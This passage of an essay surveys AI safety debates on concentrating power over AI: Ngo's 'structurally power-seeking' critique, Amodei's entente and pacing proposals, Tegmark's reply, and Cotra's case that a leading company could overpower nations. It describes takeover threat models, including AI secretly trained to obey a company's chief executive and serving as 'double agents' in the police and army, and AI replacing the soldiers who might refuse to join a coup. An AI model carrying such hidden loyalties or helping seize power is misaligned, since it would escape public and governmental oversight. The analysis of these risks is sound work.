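The measures do create part of the danger that Davidson and Hadshar fear from a merger. They increase the president's influence over AI companies, since the officials who buy from the companies, investigate them and approve their models all answer to him. This influence is also informal, which makes it harder to challenge. A company can ask a court to overturn an order, but it can't easily sue over a phone call or over its own decision to please the White House.

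The June order also briefly cut off Anthropic's customers from both models, while the company kept the weights. If this became routine, and officials or laboratory staff could keep using models that nobody else could, the gap in access between insiders and the public would grow without any merger.

The dangers that depend on having no rivals are mostly absent while several companies compete. Companies can still expose a secret loyalty in a rival's AI or help the government resist a coup, unless one company gets far ahead.

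Officials could create those dangers without formally merging any companies. If every release needed government approval, they could approve only one company's models, or only those of companies that followed their instructions. The rejected companies would still exist, but they would struggle to pay for training their next models. In June the order covered only Anthropic, and the government lifted it within weeks. If the government used the same power against all but one developer for a year or two, the country could end up with something close to a single project that Congress had never voted for.

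## Is the AI safety field itself seeking power?

Officials who restrict AI to make it safer also gain influence over it, whatever their motives. Richard Ngo, who had debated alignment with Yudkowsky in 2021, thought the same was true of the AI safety community. In July 2024, while working at OpenAI, he argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the community is "structurally power-seeking".

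By this he meant that it tends to do things that significantly increase its own power. He did not think its members were selfish, or even that their strategies were mistaken, since nobody gets much done without some power. But outsiders cannot see motives. A person who gathers money and influence to protect the world looks much like one who simply wants money and influence. He gave six examples:

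- raising a lot of money
- gaining influence inside governments and companies
- trying to control how developers shape the values of AI systems
- favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants
- keeping research and model weights private
- recruiting college and high-school students

Ngo thought the AI safety field sought power more than most advocacy movements did. Its members judge actions mainly by their results, and power helps achieve almost any result. Many also believe everyone else will act too late, so somebody needs a central plan. And they have focused on a small elite whose members share similar motives.

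### The public's defences

People often invent good reasons for doing what benefits them. Ngo thought the public had learned to discount such reasons and look at who would gain power. AI safety had already met several kinds of backlash. Critics attacked the decision to withhold models from the public and the field's dependence on billionaires. Some journalists treated the field as a conspiracy. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as bias, asked whose values the aligned systems would serve. A movement in favour of faster AI progress had also formed around open-source models.

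Few people in 2024 saw control over AI as an important kind of power. He expected that once more people did, those who were extremely good at winning power struggles would join the fights over it, and researchers would find it harder to win.

Ngo therefore recommended work that the public would see as legitimate, such as explaining the risks or designing ways to stop anyone from using AI to gain too much power. He also cared more about whether decision-makers would respond sensibly to a confusing crisis than about whether they already worried about AI.

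Ngo later added that the most useful advice might be to stop trying to "ensure" that AI goes well. Anyone who has to guarantee success must control everybody who could spoil the plan. Those people resist, which makes the planner more worried and leads them to seek more control. Ngo instead wanted people to contribute in ways that would improve the odds if the rest of the world cooperated.

This advice conflicts with the argument for a pivotal act. A contribution that works only when others cooperate may be worth very little if one careless developer is enough to kill everybody. But if the world can survive some carelessness, Ngo's advice is much safer than a plan that makes enemies of the people whose help it needs. Critch expected a pivotal-act team to have an us-against-the-world culture, which would be an extreme case of the loop Ngo described.

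### Doesn't every movement seek influence?

Several readers thought Ngo's definition covered nearly all political activity. One asked whether he was sure that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society had sought power any less. Another imagined a woman going to a networking event, hoping to find a job in housing policy, and a friend telling her this was a power-seeking move.

Ngo replied that he had compared AI safety with most other movements, not all of them, and he added rapid growth to his list of differences. But he had not measured how much power any movement sought, so the comparison is only an impression. His practical warning doesn't depend on the comparison, because a movement that seeks only an average amount of power can still provoke a backlash if people think that power is unusually dangerous.

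That may also explain a counterexample another reader raised. The Gates Foundation has enormous wealth, lobbies governments and influences which technologies get developed, yet it has worked with dozens of countries. Hardly anyone thinks vaccines will let the foundation rule them. People who say AI could give its owner control of the world, and then ask for a say in who owns it, should expect more suspicion.

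Other readers pointed to Ngo's employer, OpenAI, which was trying to build what it called the most powerful technology in history. Much of what he described as power-seeking was an attempt to restrain companies like it, and OpenAI would benefit if the AI safety community had less influence. Ngo added a note about his job and said that people already knew companies sought power. His interest in the outcome is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not make him wrong.

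A stronger objection is that asking someone else to use power is different from taking it. If a researcher at a small nonprofit persuades the US government to restrict AI, the government gains power but the researcher gains very little. Ngo answered that most proposed regulations would let AI safety specialists decide which models are allowed. That is plausible for a system that relies on expert evaluators, though officials could choose evaluators from outside the field. It is less plausible for a simple ban on large training runs, which would leave specialists little to decide.

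Readers also doubted that a gentler approach would have prevented the backlash. Ngo blamed the field's attacks on open-source AI for turning a group of anonymous posters into an organized political force. He cited flags daring the government to come and take people's GPUs, and libertarians drawn towards the movement by their opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The readers argued that people who want the fastest possible progress would have opposed almost any limit on AI. Environmentalists likewise faced resistance because they asked polluters to pay, and more tact would not have removed the costs.

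A later reviewer of the post went further, arguing that Ngo and many of his readers had badly underestimated how hard it is to keep any prominent issue out of American party politics. Laws to restrict AI need public attention, but that attention tends to divide voters by party. Explaining the risks to the public, which Ngo recommended as a legitimate strategy, could therefore produce its own backlash. Another reader concluded, less cooperatively, that the field should at least partly learn to win power struggles.

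### Letting the careful side win

The most ambitious way to seek power over AI is to stay ahead in building it. Ngo noted that AI safety advocates had helped found three leading AGI companies. They reasoned that if somebody was going to build AGI, it should be somebody careful.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied similar reasoning to countries in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He called the strategy an "entente", and it has four steps:

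1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, scales up quickly and keeps advanced chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries.
2. It uses its lead, which might be only temporary, to gain military superiority.
3. It offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
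4. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated and eventually decide that they are better off accepting the same offer.

He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The plan concentrates power in a group of countries instead of a single developer and, unlike a national project, does not merge the AI companies.

Tegmark replied within days with *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the source of the "suicide race" argument that he later used against the Manhattan Project proposal. He explained that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas both sides lose a suicide race if either one finishes. He expected even a victory by democracies to lead to an "eternal 1984" in which Big Brother was an AI that nobody could control. He also suspected that "scaling quickly" suited companies that wanted to avoid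 regulation, though he left that question for another time.

He wanted countries to develop "tool AI" instead, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve particular goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own benefit, as it does for aircraft and medicines. Regulators already expect a jet engine to fail less than 0.0001 percent of the time per hour of use. A company could not build AGI until it offered a similar numerical guarantee.

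One reader said the main disagreement was over whether loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger. Another pointed out that someone who expects to test an AGI safely in a laboratory has no reason to think the race is suicidal. Tegmark's argument is therefore very strong if alignment is far from solved, but fairly weak if a modest lead would allow enough time to solve it.

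Tegmark's alternative also needs enforcement. He expected the United States and China, once they had adopted their standards, to jointly "strong-arm" everybody else into following. Other countries would then face the two strongest states acting together, instead of the coalition of democracies they would face under the entente plan. Preventing anyone from having an uncontrolled AGI is a narrower aim than military superiority, but most countries would have little influence over the plan.

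### Amodei adds limits but keeps the lead

Amodei restated his strategy in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He still wanted a democratic coalition to become predominant in AI, but he now ranked four groups that might use AI to seize power. In order, they were the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admitted it was awkward for the head of an AI company to include the last group.

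He compared well-armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but a handful of people with an army of drones might get around these safeguards. He also thought they were already eroding in some democracies.

In June he went further, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that advanced AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He suggested that courts or a legal panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. He also thought a person facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI as good as the government's. Members of the coalition would keep authority over their own affairs but have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt similar safeguards.

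These limits mostly protect people inside the coalition. In January Amodei had written that a country facing a rival's military AI without an equivalent of its own would be like mice at war with humans. Countries that stayed outside a predominant coalition would be in that position. Amodei would reply that they could join, and that he would rather democracies had this power than a dictatorship. But a government that cannot defend itself is poorly placed to negotiate the terms of joining.

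By September, Amodei (2026) wanted AI companies to slow down so that risk prevention could catch up with the abilities of new models, as he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Under his proposal, independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would coordinate their standards and pace, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with the rest of the world. He did not want China to overtake the United States and its allies, so the length of any slowdown would still depend on how far ahead they were.

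The reaction supports Ngo's prediction that people would judge such proposals by their effect on power. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. In the United States, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial racing was dangerous but asked why the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wanted people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, even granting that his concern was genuine.

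The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not share this suspicion and all supported the proposal, even though they had more reason than most to resent Anthropic's influence.

### Relying on Claude for protection from Claude

A safety-minded company that won the AI race might become more powerful than its own government. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, explains how in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She starts by observing that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Similarly, software developers already need AI to find security flaws before attackers do, and armies may eventually need AI to defend against other armies' AI.

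This is manageable while several companies sell systems of similar quality. Cotra says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a gap in ability so large that no rival's system would be good enough to check the leader's. In her example, people might have to rely entirely on Claude, Anthropic's AI, to protect them from Claude.

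She describes two ways the leading company could use this position. It could sell its AI to the police and the army while training it to obey the company's chief executive, which would be like filling the government with double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

Cotra gives no figure for how large a lead this would take, and says it depends heavily on how quickly AI improves once it can match human AI researchers. In his June essay, Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A three-month lead would equal three years of progress at the old speed if AI made research twelve times faster, but only six months if it made research twice as fast.

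Faster research gives a company power only if three other conditions hold. Rivals must be unable to steal its models or copy them by training on their answers. Progress must continue long enough for the lead to matter, without stalling for lack of chips. And the company must turn better AI into power before anyone intervenes. A three-month lead gives it only three months to build factories and drones, however good its designs are. Cotra's double agents would need less new hardware because the army would already have installed them, so dependence on one supplier is the more worrying route to power when the lead is short.

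Cotra considered keeping several companies level with each other, but saw two problems. A tighter race leaves less time for alignment, and nobody can easily arrange for companies to progress at the same speed. She proposed two rules instead:

- A company must offer for sale any model that it uses internally.
- It must train its models to obey the law instead of the company, and have internal controls that prevent anyone from secretly training them otherwise.

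An outside body would check that companies followed both rules. The sales rule is stricter than Forethought's weight-sale rule, which covers only older models. It also has a larger drawback, because Cotra's rule would have barred Anthropic from withholding Mythos from the public while using it internally. She might answer that companies should not use a dangerous model internally either, but then defenders could not use it to repair their software.

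One reader thought full or partial nationalization was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might control the release of models and the goals developers train into them. If so, Cotra's rules would have to bind the government too, and the outside body that checked compliance could not answer to the president.

### Who changed their minds?

By 2026 many people in AI safety described centralization as a danger, but few had explicitly reversed their position. Davidson and Hadshar had already leaned against a single project in 2024, and Critch had objected to pivotal acts in 2022. The table shows how four people or groups changed their emphasis.

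| Who | Earlier position | Later position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2017: developers use a minimal aligned AGI to end the danger | 2023–2025: governments should halt the work together | More hope for an agreement, and less for alignment |
| AI Futures Project | 2025: the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* leaves one committee in control | July 2026: delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power | It had found the committee's power less than desirable |
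| MacAskill | Favoured an international AGI project | 2026: still tentatively favours one, but is more hesitant | Partly that an intelligence explosion might be milder |
| Amodei | October 2024: democracies should gain a clear lead | 2026: they should, but with limits on governments and companies | AI could bypass the usual safeguards |

MIRI made the clearest reversal, but mainly because it doubted that any team could align a superintelligence, not because it had stopped trusting small groups with power. *AI 2027* never recommended its committee, so the AI Futures Project did not abandon a plan when it called for spreading power more widely.

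Three explanations could account for the wider change, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**New arguments** are the best-supported explanation for the shift. People with quite different plans now argue that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part in a coup. Davidson and Hadshar use this argument against a national project, while Amodei uses it to demand limits on a coalition he still supports. The general worry is older, since Soares insisted in 2022 that no small group should decide humanity's future. Writers have since described in detail how a few insiders could take control, and Amodei gives this reasoning as his own.

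**Shorter timelines** explain less. Believing that AGI is close makes people more anxious to control it, but doesn't determine who they think should. Amodei wanted to slow down partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, but he kept the goal of a democratic lead. Aschenbrenner had used the prospect of AGI within a few years to argue for a national project. MacAskill became more hesitant partly because he expected a milder intelligence explosion, which is nearly the opposite of alarm about speed.

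**Lower trust** in particular leaders and governments has affected some people, such as the reader who stopped weighing the benefits of a national project after considering whom President Trump would put in charge. Amodei's remark about eroding safeguards suggests that he trusted some democracies less, but he published it before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February, so the dispute cannot have caused it. MIRI, by contrast, became more hopeful about governments in 2023. None of the four in the table named distrust of a particular leader as the main reason for a change.

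Altman shows how selectively people can worry about concentrated power. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he named two major risks, losing control of AI and an excessive concentration of power in one person or company. The second risk leaves out governments, and Altman had earlier said that AGI might be better as a government project.

### Who still wants central control?

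Aschenbrenner and MacAskill made the most explicit cases for centralizing AI development. Aschenbrenner argued for a national project, and MacAskill for an international one. Amodei wants separate companies to develop AI, but he also wants a predominant coalition.

Tegmark thinks the field has increasingly split into two camps, one of which wants its own group to reach superintelligence first because it believes somebody inevitably will. An effective altruist who shared his post in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* claimed that this camp held the vast majority of effective altruism's money, power and influence. The writer, who had largely stopped identifying with the movement for this reason, gave no count, so the claim is better evidence of how bitter the split had become than of how large each camp is.

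People who want to stop the race may also want central control, though over who may build AI rather than over the AI itself. In the discussion of his post, Ngo described MIRI as an advocacy organization whose policies "strongly centralize power". The treaty MIRI researchers drafted in 2025, which would give the United States and China vetoes, fits that description.
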